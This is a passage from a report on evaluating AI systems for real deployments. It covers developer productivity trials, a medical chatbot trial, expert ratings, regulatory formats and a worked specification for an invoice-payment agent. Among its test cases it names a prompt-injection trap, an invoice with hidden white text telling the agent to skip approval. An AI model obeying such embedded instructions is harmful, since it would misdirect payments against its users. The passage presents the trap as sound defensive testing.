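The outcome measure matters here, as it did for merged code. Becker and colleagues point out that some earlier field experiments found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code or submitted changes. A developer with an AI tool can increase both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Another experiment found a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a very basic web server. That task is specific and clearly described, but it is unlike most software work, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

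The 19% slowdown was measured in early 2025 among experts working on large, familiar projects, so it shouldn't be read as a finding about current tools. METR tried to update the result with a new experiment but had problems doing so. The experiment, reported in February 2026, included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI changed completion time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten original developers who took part again, and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers.

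METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers had trouble recording their time because they worked on other things while an agent ran. METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

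The experiment used real tasks and random assignment, but it was still unreliable once participants could choose which tasks to submit. An office that let its clerks choose the invoices for a trial of an AI system would risk a similar distortion, for or against the system depending on the clerks' preferences.

The same data weakly suggest that people can judge individual tasks better than they judge the average. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and a 12% speed-up on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Perhaps the developers knew roughly where AI would help but not by how much. However, the tasks with the greatest expected benefit were the most likely to be missing, and the analysis can't remove this selection problem.

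Asking people is easier, but METR has doubts about their answers. In its May 2026 AI usage survey, participants reported working a median of three times as fast with AI, while the median increase they reported in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group it examined, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

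### Medical advice with and without the patient

Software agents can often work alone, but a chatbot that gives medical advice depends on what its users tell it and how they use its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters in an Oxford-led randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home develops symptoms, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant to each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally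 use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted health website.

Each participant chose a course of action in up to two scenarios and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models, and later ran a version in which GPT-4o simulated the patient in conversations with each of the three models.

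| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Without a control group, the researchers would have known that people with chatbots often chose wrongly, but not that they would have done at least as well with a search engine.

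Transcripts of the conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, much less often than when they were given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important information out of their first message, and only seven of those mentioned further symptoms later. Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

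The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also checked whether a standard benchmark would have revealed the problem. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

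That result counts against the exam benchmark, but the test of the models alone should also worry advocates of named tasks. It used the same scenarios and questions that the participants faced, yet it overestimated their success at identifying relevant conditions by about 60 points. An evaluator could have named the task "identify the likely condition from these symptoms", tested that, and approved a chatbot that left its users no better informed than a web search would have. A deployment task includes its users and conditions, and in this case the users mattered most.

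Simulated users were a weak substitute for real people. They were right more often and much more consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

Participants in the trial read about symptoms instead of having them, and a frightened person might behave differently. The data come from August to October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit. They planned and registered the trial with human participants in advance, but added the comparisons with models alone and simulated patients afterwards.

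The lesson applies more to some jobs than to others. If the invoice agent releases small payments by itself, its decisions take effect without a user's involvement. But when it flags a doubtful invoice, the clerk has to understand why and then act on the flag. A test that counts only correct flags would leave out that step, much as the test of the models alone left out the patients.

### What experts made of task descriptions

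Trials with real users are slow, so evaluators might hope to get most of the benefit by describing a task to people who understand AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, tried this in 2022. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two exercises that used tasks such as giving a manicure, designing a product and doing office administration, taken from exams that certify workers in six occupations. The exercises predate ChatGPT, so the ratings are out of date, but the difficulties the experts had are largely unrelated to the technology of the time.

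In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated their confidence that AI could carry out each of 13 tasks, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"). Average ratings ranged from 10% to 92% across the tasks, a large difference that an overall rating of "AI at work" would not have shown. At least seven of the 12 agreed on each of nine tasks, answering yes for four and no for five. They split on the other four.

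Kalamova counts the nine as consensus, though a majority of seven can leave five people who disagree or don't know. The experts also differed in general optimism. Across the 13 tasks, one expert averaged 30%, another averaged 73%, and the other ten averaged between 40% and 60%. An organisation that consulted only one of those two would have formed a very different view of the same tasks.

Many experts complained that they didn't have enough context. One task was to create a three-dimensional model with design software, but the description didn't specify the object. The description of another task, chemical waving, left out the type of hair, which affects how long the product has to stay on. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved. The experts also made different assumptions about the AI system. Some tasks looked feasible for a specialised machine in a controlled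 workplace but not for a general-purpose robot in an unpredictable one, and the instructions didn't specify which to imagine.

Tasks with short descriptions tended to get higher ratings. In cosmetology, the experts' average confidence was 35% for a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% for chemical waving, which came with detailed instructions. A short description may make a task look easier by leaving out the difficult parts. But the manicure may also be easier, since it involves less risk and dexterity, and Kalamova doesn't claim to know which is right. The OECD could have tested this by randomly assigning experts a long or short description of the same task.

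The experts liked having each task split into steps. Many said this gave them a clearer idea of what the work required, and it let them mark some steps as feasible even when they doubted that a system could do the whole task. They also warned that errors can build up over many consecutive steps, so a system that can do each step may still fail at the whole task.

In a second exercise in September 2022, the experts rated AI on capabilities such as logical reasoning, sensory perception and dexterity, instead of on the tasks themselves. They also rated how much of each capability a human would need for the task. The organisers hoped this would free the experts from the details of unfamiliar jobs. They added videos, which most experts found useful, but the ratings caused new confusion. The categories overlapped, and the scale's three levels lacked clear thresholds. Some experts couldn't tell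 whether to rate AI's dexterity in general or its dexterity in this particular task, and many chose "Don't know".

In *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, the final chapter of the same OECD volume, Elliott calls the second exercise only a partial success. The experts still thought it helpful to consider capabilities separately, but they lacked concrete examples of each level. The OECD has since worked on scales that provide such examples.

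### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody ran an AI system on the 13 tasks as part of these exercises, so it's impossible to tell whether the experts were right. Seven experts could agree because they share a misconception.

A related OECD exercise allowed a rare check of expert judgements against an AI system's results. In the summer and autumn of 2022, experts rated whether AI could answer science questions from PISA, an international school test. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 that autumn, and Elliott reports that its results on the questions closely matched the experts' combined ratings. Individual experts had disagreed a good deal about particular questions, so the accuracy came from combining their judgements.

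Ratings of an adult numeracy test went less well. They implied that AI had become slightly worse at the test since 2016, which Elliott considers implausible. The numeracy experts hadn't known whether to imagine a system for one type of question or for the whole subject. For the science test, the OECD first described the subject and gave sample questions, then asked the experts to imagine a single system that had to answer the rest. This clearer wording may explain the better result, but the subject had also changed, and science questions may be easier to rate.

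Even the experts' judgements of specific questions relied partly on benchmarks. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the OECD's methods in the same volume, found that experts based their ratings on whichever published test results they knew. Their numerical ratings differed widely, and much of the disagreement arose because nobody could keep up with thousands of results. In discussion, however, the experts shared references and mostly agreed on what AI could do. The OECD eventually shifted its effort towards published test results, using experts to select and interpret them. Elliott concludes that policymakers need both.

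### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested directly whether naming the task makes judgements more accurate. To do so, researchers would need a set of AI deployments with known outcomes. They would randomly assign evaluators to receive either overall scores or a named task with its requirements, and give both groups the same time and budget. Each evaluator would predict how the system did, and the researchers would compare the predictions with what happened.

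Some research comes close to addressing part of this question. In an exercise in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), people had two or three minutes to predict a model's accuracy from a description of the model, the task and the scoring method. The exercise had no comparison group that judged from overall scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding by Carlini that people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. It also cites research in which human predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable. Together with the developers' forecasts, these findings are a fair amount of evidence against the idea that an expert can tell from a task description whether AI will succeed.

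The case for testing under realistic conditions is stronger. Test scores were higher than maintainers' acceptance rates in all three projects that METR examined, and models did better alone than with real users in the medical trial. In both studies, the easier test made the systems look more useful than the fuller one did. This evidence covers only two fields, and researchers may be more inclined to investigate benchmarks whose scores they already suspect are too high. Still, a buyer who has only a convenient test to go on should probably expect it to overstate how useful a system is.

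These comparisons treat the result of the more realistic test as the truth and measure how far the other result lies from it, so they can't show that the realistic test is the less accurate one. More studies of the same design would have the same weakness. METR used a maintainer's opinion as the truth, but maintainers refused about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. The medical trial used an answer that three doctors had agreed on for an invented patient. A test of predictive validity would need a later outcome that doesn't depend on the evaluators, such as the number of bugs that users find in the merged code or what happens to actual patients.

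The studies also don't show how much task-level testing is worth paying for. A maintainer's review takes far more skilled time than an automated test, and none of these researchers measured how many bad decisions such reviews prevent. The vendor of the invoice agent may be better able to find out than any of its customers. If it has sold the agent to several hundred offices, and some of them first ran a trial on their own invoices, the vendor could check whether those trials predicted later payment errors better than the benchmark score did.

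## Naming the task and writing down its requirements

Somebody has to write down what a trial will test before anyone collects old invoices, whether one office is running a single trial or a vendor is comparing several hundred. The people who pick the invoices, run the agent and grade its work may never meet, and without a written specification each of them will work from a slightly different idea of the job.

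### Start from the decision

The person writing the requirements begins with the decision that the result will inform. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this the "question of interest" in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft for drug companies. One of its examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify people at low risk, and its question is which participants can go home. Stating the question this way makes it clear that a mistake could lead to someone having the reaction far from a hospital.

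The finance manager has to decide whether the agent may release payments under $1,000 without review. Writing this down also brings up alternatives, such as using the agent only to prepare payments for a clerk or letting it pay only a few long-standing suppliers. Each option needs a different test, because a wrong match takes up a minute of the clerk's time if the agent only prepares payments but may cost the office $900 if the agent releases them.

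Mansouri and Arai want anyone who publishes a benchmark for deployment decisions to name the action the score should support, and to report for how many candidates the score settles whether to take that action. In their materials data, this changed which model came out best. In all 50 random splits, the model that predicted energies most accurately was not the one that settled the most band-gap decisions.

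### What to write down

After the decision, the next thing to write down is who will use the system or act on its output. The medical trial showed how much these people affect results, since the chatbots did far worse with real users than when tested on their own.

The writer then lists what the system receives, in the form in which it arrives, and which tools and permissions it has. Tools can greatly affect performance. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, gave language models 15 tasks with public transport and city data. In one condition the models answered in a single attempt, and in another they had a workspace where they could open the files, run code and correct their output. Among the Qwen models with more than two billion parameters, the workspace raised pass rates by 24 to 65 percentage points. Permissions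 also limit the damage an agent can do. For example, a forger can't trick an agent into changing a supplier's bank account if the agent can't edit supplier records.

The requirements need to describe the output in terms a grader can check. García-Carrasco and colleagues specify the files that a model must produce for each task and grade only those files. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is the contents of the accounting system after the agent has run.

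Next, the writer lists the errors that matter and sets a separate limit on how often each may happen. The writer also limits time and cost, since an agent that reads every invoice ten times may be accurate but too expensive. Finally, the writer lists the cases that the system must hand to a person and the conditions under which the assessment applies.

### Where the requirements come from

Job analysis means breaking a job into its tasks and recording how often each comes up, what it requires and what happens if someone does it badly. In the accounts office, the writer might sit beside the clerks for a few days, including the last days of the month, and note every step they take. Written procedures help, but people often depart from them for good reasons.

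Interviews work best when they are about particular cases. If the writer asks a clerk how she checks invoices, she will probably describe the official procedure. If he asks about the last invoice that caused trouble, she may remember a supplier that changed its name after a merger and so appeared in the system as unfamiliar. Psychologists call this way of collecting specific good and bad events the critical incident technique.

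Past records show how common each kind of case is and which errors to worry about. Suppose the office received 24,000 invoices last year and the clerks made 216 wrong payments, or 0.9%. Of these, 118 were for the wrong amount, 85 were duplicates and 13 went to the wrong supplier. The last group is the smallest, but the files show that five of those payments went to invented suppliers and that the office never got the money back. This is a reason to send every new supplier to a clerk, however well the agent does on average. The true number of errors is probably higher than 216, since a supplier who gets paid twice may not report it.

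The manager also uses the records to revise her first list, which allowed one bad payment in a thousand. Her own clerks make nine in a thousand, so under that limit she would have to reject an agent that made half as many mistakes as they do.

Costs give her another way to set the limit. Let p be the agent's rate of wrong payments per invoice, q the clerks' rate, and L the average loss from a wrong payment. A clerk costs c per invoice and the agent costs a. The agent is cheaper when

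a + pL < c + qL, which is the same as p < q + (c − a)/L

With q at 0.9%, L at $300, c at $4 and a at $1, the agent is cheaper as long as p stays below 1.9%. On cost alone, the manager could accept twice as many wrong payments as she has now. But mistakes also annoy suppliers and worry the auditors, so she sets the limit at fewer than 1% of invoices, close to the clerks' own error rate.

### What clerks and evaluators each miss

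A clerk who has done the job for ten years no longer notices much of what she knows. She may not think to mention that the cleaning company bills the same amount every month, so identical amounts are normal. An outsider who writes a rule against duplicates would stop that payment every month.

Data engineering has similar traps. The standard format for public transport timetables can list a 1:30 a.m. stop as 25:30, because it belongs to the previous day's service. García-Carrasco and colleagues included this rule in their tasks. An evaluator who had never worked with timetables might have marked correct times as errors.

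Evaluators know about failures that clerks have never seen in a colleague. An agent can make up an order number, obey an instruction that a forger hid in an invoice, or repeat the same mistake 300 times in a morning. Evaluators also know how tests go wrong. García-Carrasco and colleagues, for example, ran their checking programs on deliberately faulty outputs to make sure the programs rejected them.

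They also cite a re-examination of ELT-Bench, a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. The best agent had produced only 11.3% of the required data models correctly, but most of the failed transformation tasks turned out to have benchmark faults, including ambiguous specifications, rigid checking scripts and wrong reference answers. The original score therefore probably made the agents look less capable than they were, whereas the software and medical tests in the last section made systems look better. An evaluator can choose a realistic task and still specify it badly, and the resulting error can raise or lower the score.

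### Three established formats

The EU's AI Act, the FDA's draft guidance and the rules for automated vehicles each have a standard way of describing what a system is for. They differ in who writes the description and what the writer can leave out.

The AI Act's term for the task is "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, so the vendor would write this statement rather than the office. Because sales material counts, a vendor would find it harder to advertise an agent for all of accounts payable and later argue that it was only meant for matching. The Act also defines a system's performance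 as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a vague purpose makes any claim about performance vague too.

The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A clerk who approves the whole queue without reading it would be an example. Article 9, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the risks of high-risk systems be assessed under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 9* also calls for testing these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". An invoice agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the office can still follow the same rule.

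Intended purpose, a concept typical of product-safety law, fits general-purpose systems such as chatbots awkwardly, as Bertuzzi (2025) points out in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*. Some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to regulation. A buyer can learn from such an exclusion which uses the provider rules out, but not how well the system performs in the remaining uses.

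In what the FDA calls the context of use, the drug company states the model's role and scope, how people will use its output, and what other evidence will help to answer the question. In the hospital example, the model alone determines who goes home. The FDA contrasts this with a factory where a model inspects images of every vial of a drug to check the fill level. Staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model isn't the only check.

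This comparison is used to judge risk, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong answer would be. Both are high for the hospital patients, so the risk is high. For the vials, the consequence is high but the influence is low, so the risk is medium. The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria for riskier uses. If a person works with the model, the FDA also expects the company to test the two together.

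For the invoice agent, a clerk's review would reduce the model's influence but not the consequence of a wrong payment. The $1,000 limit reduces that consequence. The manager can use either one to keep the risk down, and her specification should record which she relies on.

The FDA takes a similar approach to laboratory methods that replace animal tests. The National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that the FDA's database of past uses carries a warning that a method's inclusion in an earlier review does not mean it is generally approved. By the same reasoning, an AI system's successful trial at one office does not mean it is approved for use at another.

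Makers of automated vehicles write an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a particular driving system is designed to operate. These can include places, times of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2020) takes this definition from the engineering association SAE. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

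The domain determines what a safety test has to cover. ASAM, a standards body, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose routes may include pedestrians and cyclists, with a system for a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions. Tests with cyclists are essential for the shuttle and nearly irrelevant to the motorway system.

The writer also has to plan for when the conditions no longer hold. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the vehicle must then hand control back to a driver or reach a minimum-risk state. If the developers can't show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, they may need to narrow those conditions.

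A list of conditions doesn't define good driving, so it needs a companion document. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The law firm Sidley had described the draft of one of them in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft links the operational design domain to a safety case, in which the manufacturer sets safety objectives, identifies hazards and shows that it has tested the system enough for its intended scope. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and use what they learn to update the list of hazards.

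| Format | What the writer must state | What it leaves for another document | The invoice agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use, with its context and conditions | Error limits | Matching invoices and releasing small payments for offices of this size |
| Context of use | The model's role, how people use its output, and what other evidence counts | Acceptance criteria, which go into a later test plan | The only check on payments under $1,000 |
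| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the system may operate | What counts as doing the job well | Invoices in English and in dollars, in the present accounting software |

None of the three would be enough on its own for the finance manager. The first two help her little with foreign invoices unless the writer thinks to mention them, and the third has no place to record the clerk's role.

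### The invoice specification

With the records, the interviews and these formats to draw on, the office can write its specification in full.

| Item | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may release payments under $1,000 without review |
| Users | Two clerks, who take the cases the agent passes on, and the finance manager, who answers for all payments |
| Inputs | About 2,000 supplier invoices a month as PDFs and scans, about 200 of them handwritten; purchase orders; payment history |
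| Tools and permissions | The agent may read orders, supplier records and past payments, and may release payments under $1,000. It may not edit an order or a supplier's record |
| Output | For each invoice, a link to the right purchase order or a note that there is none, followed by a payment or an entry in the clerks' queue with a reason |
| Matching | The agent matches at least 95% of invoices correctly |
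| Wrong payments | The agent releases a wrong payment on fewer than 1% of invoices. "Wrong" means the wrong supplier, the wrong amount or a second payment for the same invoice |
| Handover | The agent passes every invoice from a new supplier to a clerk, along with every change of bank details and every sum of $1,000 or more. "New" means that the office has never paid the supplier before |
| Clerks' workload | The agent passes on no more than 200 sound invoices a month needlessly |
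| Time and cost | One working day and $1 per invoice |
| Limits | English-language invoices in dollars, up to 2,500 a month, with the present accounting software, model and harness. Other invoices go straight to a clerk, and a change of software, model or harness requires a new assessment |

The requirements depend on each other. If the agent matches 95% of invoices correctly, it could mismatch 100 a month, but it must release fewer than 20 wrong payments. At least 81 of those 100 mismatches must therefore not lead to a wrong payment, for instance because the sums disagree and the agent passes the invoice to a clerk.

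Both percentages refer to all the invoices the agent receives. If it releases 1,200 payments a month and 19 are wrong, that is just under 1% of invoices but 1.6% of payments. An agent could keep its wrong payments down by releasing almost nothing, but it would then exceed the limit of 200 needless referrals.

A vague specification might read, "The agent handles accounts payable accurately and refers unusual cases to staff." Suppose an agent matches 97% of invoices correctly, releases 30 wrong payments a month and pays six new suppliers without asking anyone. An evaluator with only that sentence could easily pass the agent, because 97% sounds accurate and the sentence doesn't say that a new supplier is an unusual case. Under the full specification, the agent meets the matching requirement but fails the requirements on wrong payments (1.5%) and new suppliers.

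### Faults and how they appear

Even the long version of the specification doesn't mention freight. An invoice for $940 against an order for $900 may be wrong, or it may include $40 of freight that the office always pays. Graders usually discover a gap like this when they start asking questions. If they don't ask, it shows up later, when two graders give different verdicts on the same invoice. Missing context can also make the job look easier than it is, which may be why the OECD's experts gave higher ratings to tasks with short descriptions. Here, one more line would fill the gap, such as allowing up to $50 for freight.

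Some requirements, such as "uses good judgement on doubtful invoices", sound sensible but leave a grader nothing to check. The writer can find these by trying to invent an output that would clearly fail. If that's impossible, or if two graders can't agree that the output fails, the requirement needs to be replaced, in this case with a list of the invoices that count as doubtful. A requirement can also be easy to check but too strict. A rule that the supplier's name must match letter for letter would fail an agent for treating "Smith & Co." and "Smith and Company" as the same firm, much like the rigid scripts in ELT-Bench.

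A vendor that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that its agent passes. Suppose the agent matches 93% of the test invoices and the vendor then suggests that 92% is a reasonable standard for the industry. Had the agent scored 88%, the vendor could have suggested 87%. Signs of this practice are a threshold just below the result and no dated document that contains it. The manager's change, from one wrong payment in a thousand to fewer than 1% of invoices, was legitimate because she based it on the clerks' records before anyone had run the agent. If she needs to change a limit after the trial has begun, she can follow the FDA's guidance and report the change as a deviation from the plan. She should then test the agent against the new limit on invoices that nobody has used yet.

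The fault that most favours the vendor is limiting the task to what the system does well. Suppose the agent correctly matches 99% of the 1,800 typed invoices but only half of the 200 handwritten ones. Its overall rate is (1,782 + 100) ÷ 2,000, or 94.1%, which fails the requirement. If the specification leaves out handwritten invoices, the same agent passes with 99%.

Narrowing a task can also be legitimate. Developers of automated vehicles sometimes have to limit the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in, and the vehicle must still respond safely outside them. The office could likewise exclude handwritten invoices if the agent recognises them and sends them to a clerk. The clerks would then get 200 extra invoices a month, as many as the whole allowance for needless referrals. The manager can compare that extra work with the benefit of using the agent for the rest, but if the exclusion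 is easy to miss in the task description, she sees only the 99%.

### Two writers, one decision

An easy way to find such faults is to have two people write the specification without talking to each other. The head clerk and an outside evaluator could each start from the same one-sentence decision, records and blank headings, then compare their drafts line by line.

Differences in wording don't matter. An item that only one writer listed usually goes in. The clerk might be the only one to list credit notes, which reduce what the office owes, and the evaluator the only one to list instructions hidden in the text of an invoice. The manager settles real disagreements. For example, the clerk may count a payment as wrong only if the money went astray, while the evaluator also counts a correct payment that the agent charged to the wrong department's budget. Neither can settle that from the records,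 because it depends on what the manager is willing to answer for.

The two drafts may use the same word to mean different things. Both may forbid duplicates, for example, but the clerk means a repeated invoice number and the evaluator means a second bill for the same goods. To find such disagreements, each writer can grade the same 20 past invoices using only their own draft. They can then trace each difference in their verdicts to a line in one of the drafts.

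The two writers may agree and still both be wrong. People who have worked in the same office for years are likely to overlook the same things, so at least one writer should come from outside it. If the drafts have almost nothing in common, the sentence describing the decision was probably too vague, and the manager should rewrite it before anyone works on the rest.

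## Choosing which tasks to test

The agent will handle about 2,000 invoices a month for as long as the office uses it, but an evaluator can test it on perhaps a few hundred. If those are easier than the rest, the test will overstate the agent's performance, even if the specification is well written.

### List, group and draw

The evaluator begins by listing all the work the system would handle. Survey statisticians call this list a sampling frame. For the invoice agent, the obvious list is all 24,000 of last year's invoices, including those the clerks refused to pay. The archive of paid invoices is the easiest source, but it leaves out the rejected ones, including any frauds the clerks caught. The list should cover a whole year because December's invoices may look quite different from June's.

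The evaluator then sorts the list into groups. The invoices in a group should be about equally hard for the agent and about equally costly to get wrong. An invoice that fits two groups goes into the rarer one, so that each invoice counts only once.

A purely random draw of 400 invoices would contain about 300 ordinary ones and four that repeat an invoice the office has already paid. Four is far too few. An agent that misses a quarter of all repeats would still catch all four about one time in three. The evaluator can do better by also taking into account the cost of failure. A version of a standard rule in survey statistics, Neyman allocation, sets the number of test cases from each group in proportion to

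N × L × √(p(1 − p))

N is the number of invoices in the group each month, L is the average loss from a wrong payment, and p is a guess at how often the agent will release a wrong payment. The square root measures how much the outcome varies from case to case. It is zero if the agent always gets the group right or always gets it wrong, and one test case is then enough. For a fixed number of cases, this rule gives the most precise estimate of the total monthly loss.

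| Group | Invoices a month | Loss per wrong payment | Guessed error rate | Cases drawn by frequency | Cases drawn by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, known supplier, agrees with the order | 1,500 | $300 | 0.2% | 300 | 140 |
| Handwritten | 200 | $300 | 5% | 40 | 90 |
| Amount differs from the order | 200 | $100 | 10% | 40 | 40 |
| New supplier or new bank details | 80 | $900 | 5% | 16 | 110 |
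| Repeat of a paid invoice | 20 | $300 | 20% | 4 | 20 |

Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the evaluator samples at random within each group and then weights each group by its true share of the month's invoices.

Suppose the agent passes every new supplier and every change of bank details to a clerk, and makes no mistakes on the ordinary invoices. It releases wrong payments on 9 of the 90 handwritten invoices, 2 of the 40 with a different amount and 5 of the 20 repeats. That is 16 out of 400, or 4%, but the test contains a much larger share of difficult invoices than a normal month does. In a normal month, the same error rates would produce 20, 10 and 5 wrong payments, or 35 in total. That is 1.75% of all invoices, so the agent still fails the requirement of fewer than 1%.

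The separate results also suggest sending the handwritten invoices straight to the clerks. The estimate would then fall to 15 wrong payments a month and the agent would pass, but the clerks would have more work.

### Adding traps

Some dangerous cases are too rare to draw from the records. The office paid five invoices from invented suppliers last year, and a random draw of 400 from 24,000 would most likely contain none of them. The evaluator has to make such cases, preferably by copying a real invoice and changing one thing, so that a failure has a clear cause. A small set might include these:

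- An invoice from a long-standing supplier with a forger's bank account in place of the real one.
- A second bill for goods the office has already paid for, under a new invoice number.
- An invoice with tiny white text that tells the agent to skip the approval step.
- The cleaning company's usual monthly bill, for the same amount as last month.

The last one is a legitimate invoice that only looks suspicious. Without cases like it, an agent that refused everything would get full marks on the traps.

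The results for traps should stay out of the monthly estimate, because the evaluator decided how many to include. If the agent pays 4 of 40 forged invoices, that doesn't mean 10% of its payments will go to forgers. But the specification requires the agent to pass on every change of bank details, so the agent fails if it pays even one forged invoice.

### Why convenient cases flatter

To save time, an evaluator could test the agent on 400 typed invoices from the paid archive, where the records already link each one to its purchase order. The agent in the example would release no wrong payments on those invoices and would pass, although its true rate of wrong payments is nearly twice the limit.

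This problem is hard to avoid because what makes a case easy to collect also tends to make it easy for an AI system. A tidy invoice has a complete file and an undisputed answer, while one that two people argued over for a week may have a missing order, a dozen emails and no agreed answer. The evaluator then has nothing to grade against and may drop the case. At a minimum, the evaluator should report how many cases were dropped from each group.

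The makers of public benchmarks face the same pressure. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which describes a benchmark of professional services work, says that existing tests of agents are often narrow and simplistic and don't capture how professionals spend their days. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, chose its tasks based on a survey of how professionals divide their time. This is the same idea as drawing invoices by frequency, applied to a much larger body of work.

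### How much work public tests cover

For the whole economy, the closest equivalent to the office's list of invoices is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and their tasks. It also has ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is in its occupation.

In October 2026, Mercor published a map that matched 29 benchmarks to O*NET's 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Only 208 occupations, fewer than a quarter, had at least one task that five or more benchmark items covered. This count is generous because the average occupation has about 20 tasks and needs only one covered task to be included. Five items are also far too few to estimate an error rate.

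However, many of the 923 occupations consist mostly of physical work, so nobody should expect tests of office software to cover them all. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the gaps, because showing how much work is unmeasured helps advertise its services. According to Sacra's *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking*, the company can use its large pool of vetted experts to write benchmarks, grade outputs and produce training data.

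An academic project reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *AI Agents for Human Work* finds that benchmarks for agents concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other work. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* describes how the researchers matched benchmark examples to work activities and skills. To save money, they matched random batches of five examples from each benchmark and stopped when a new batch added less than 0.1% to the coverage. In practice, they used every example from benchmarks with fewer than 300 and about 300 examples from most of the others. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 8,622 examples.

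Neither study measured how well AI systems do the work that benchmarks miss. A system might be good at that work without its published scores showing it. A model's many benchmark results may come mostly from writing software, which is a poor sample of what the finance manager's office does.

An O*NET task is also much broader than a deployment task. A benchmark could cover invoice checking, for example, and still contain no handwritten invoices.

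### GDPval and work set by professionals

OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in September 2025 to test models on work with economic value. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work, for a total of 44. GPT-4o labeled each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not, and the researchers weighted the labels by the tasks' relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital.

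Professionals then wrote the test tasks from their own work. They had an average of 14 years of experience, and each had to pass an interview and a quiz. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. One task is to make a touring band's stage plan, showing where every microphone and monitor goes. An average of five reviewers checked each task. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

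Unlike the usual exam-style benchmark, GDPval requires a piece of work that a professional would hand to a client or a manager. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI system's version with a professional's, without being told which is which, and say which is better. In the original study, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

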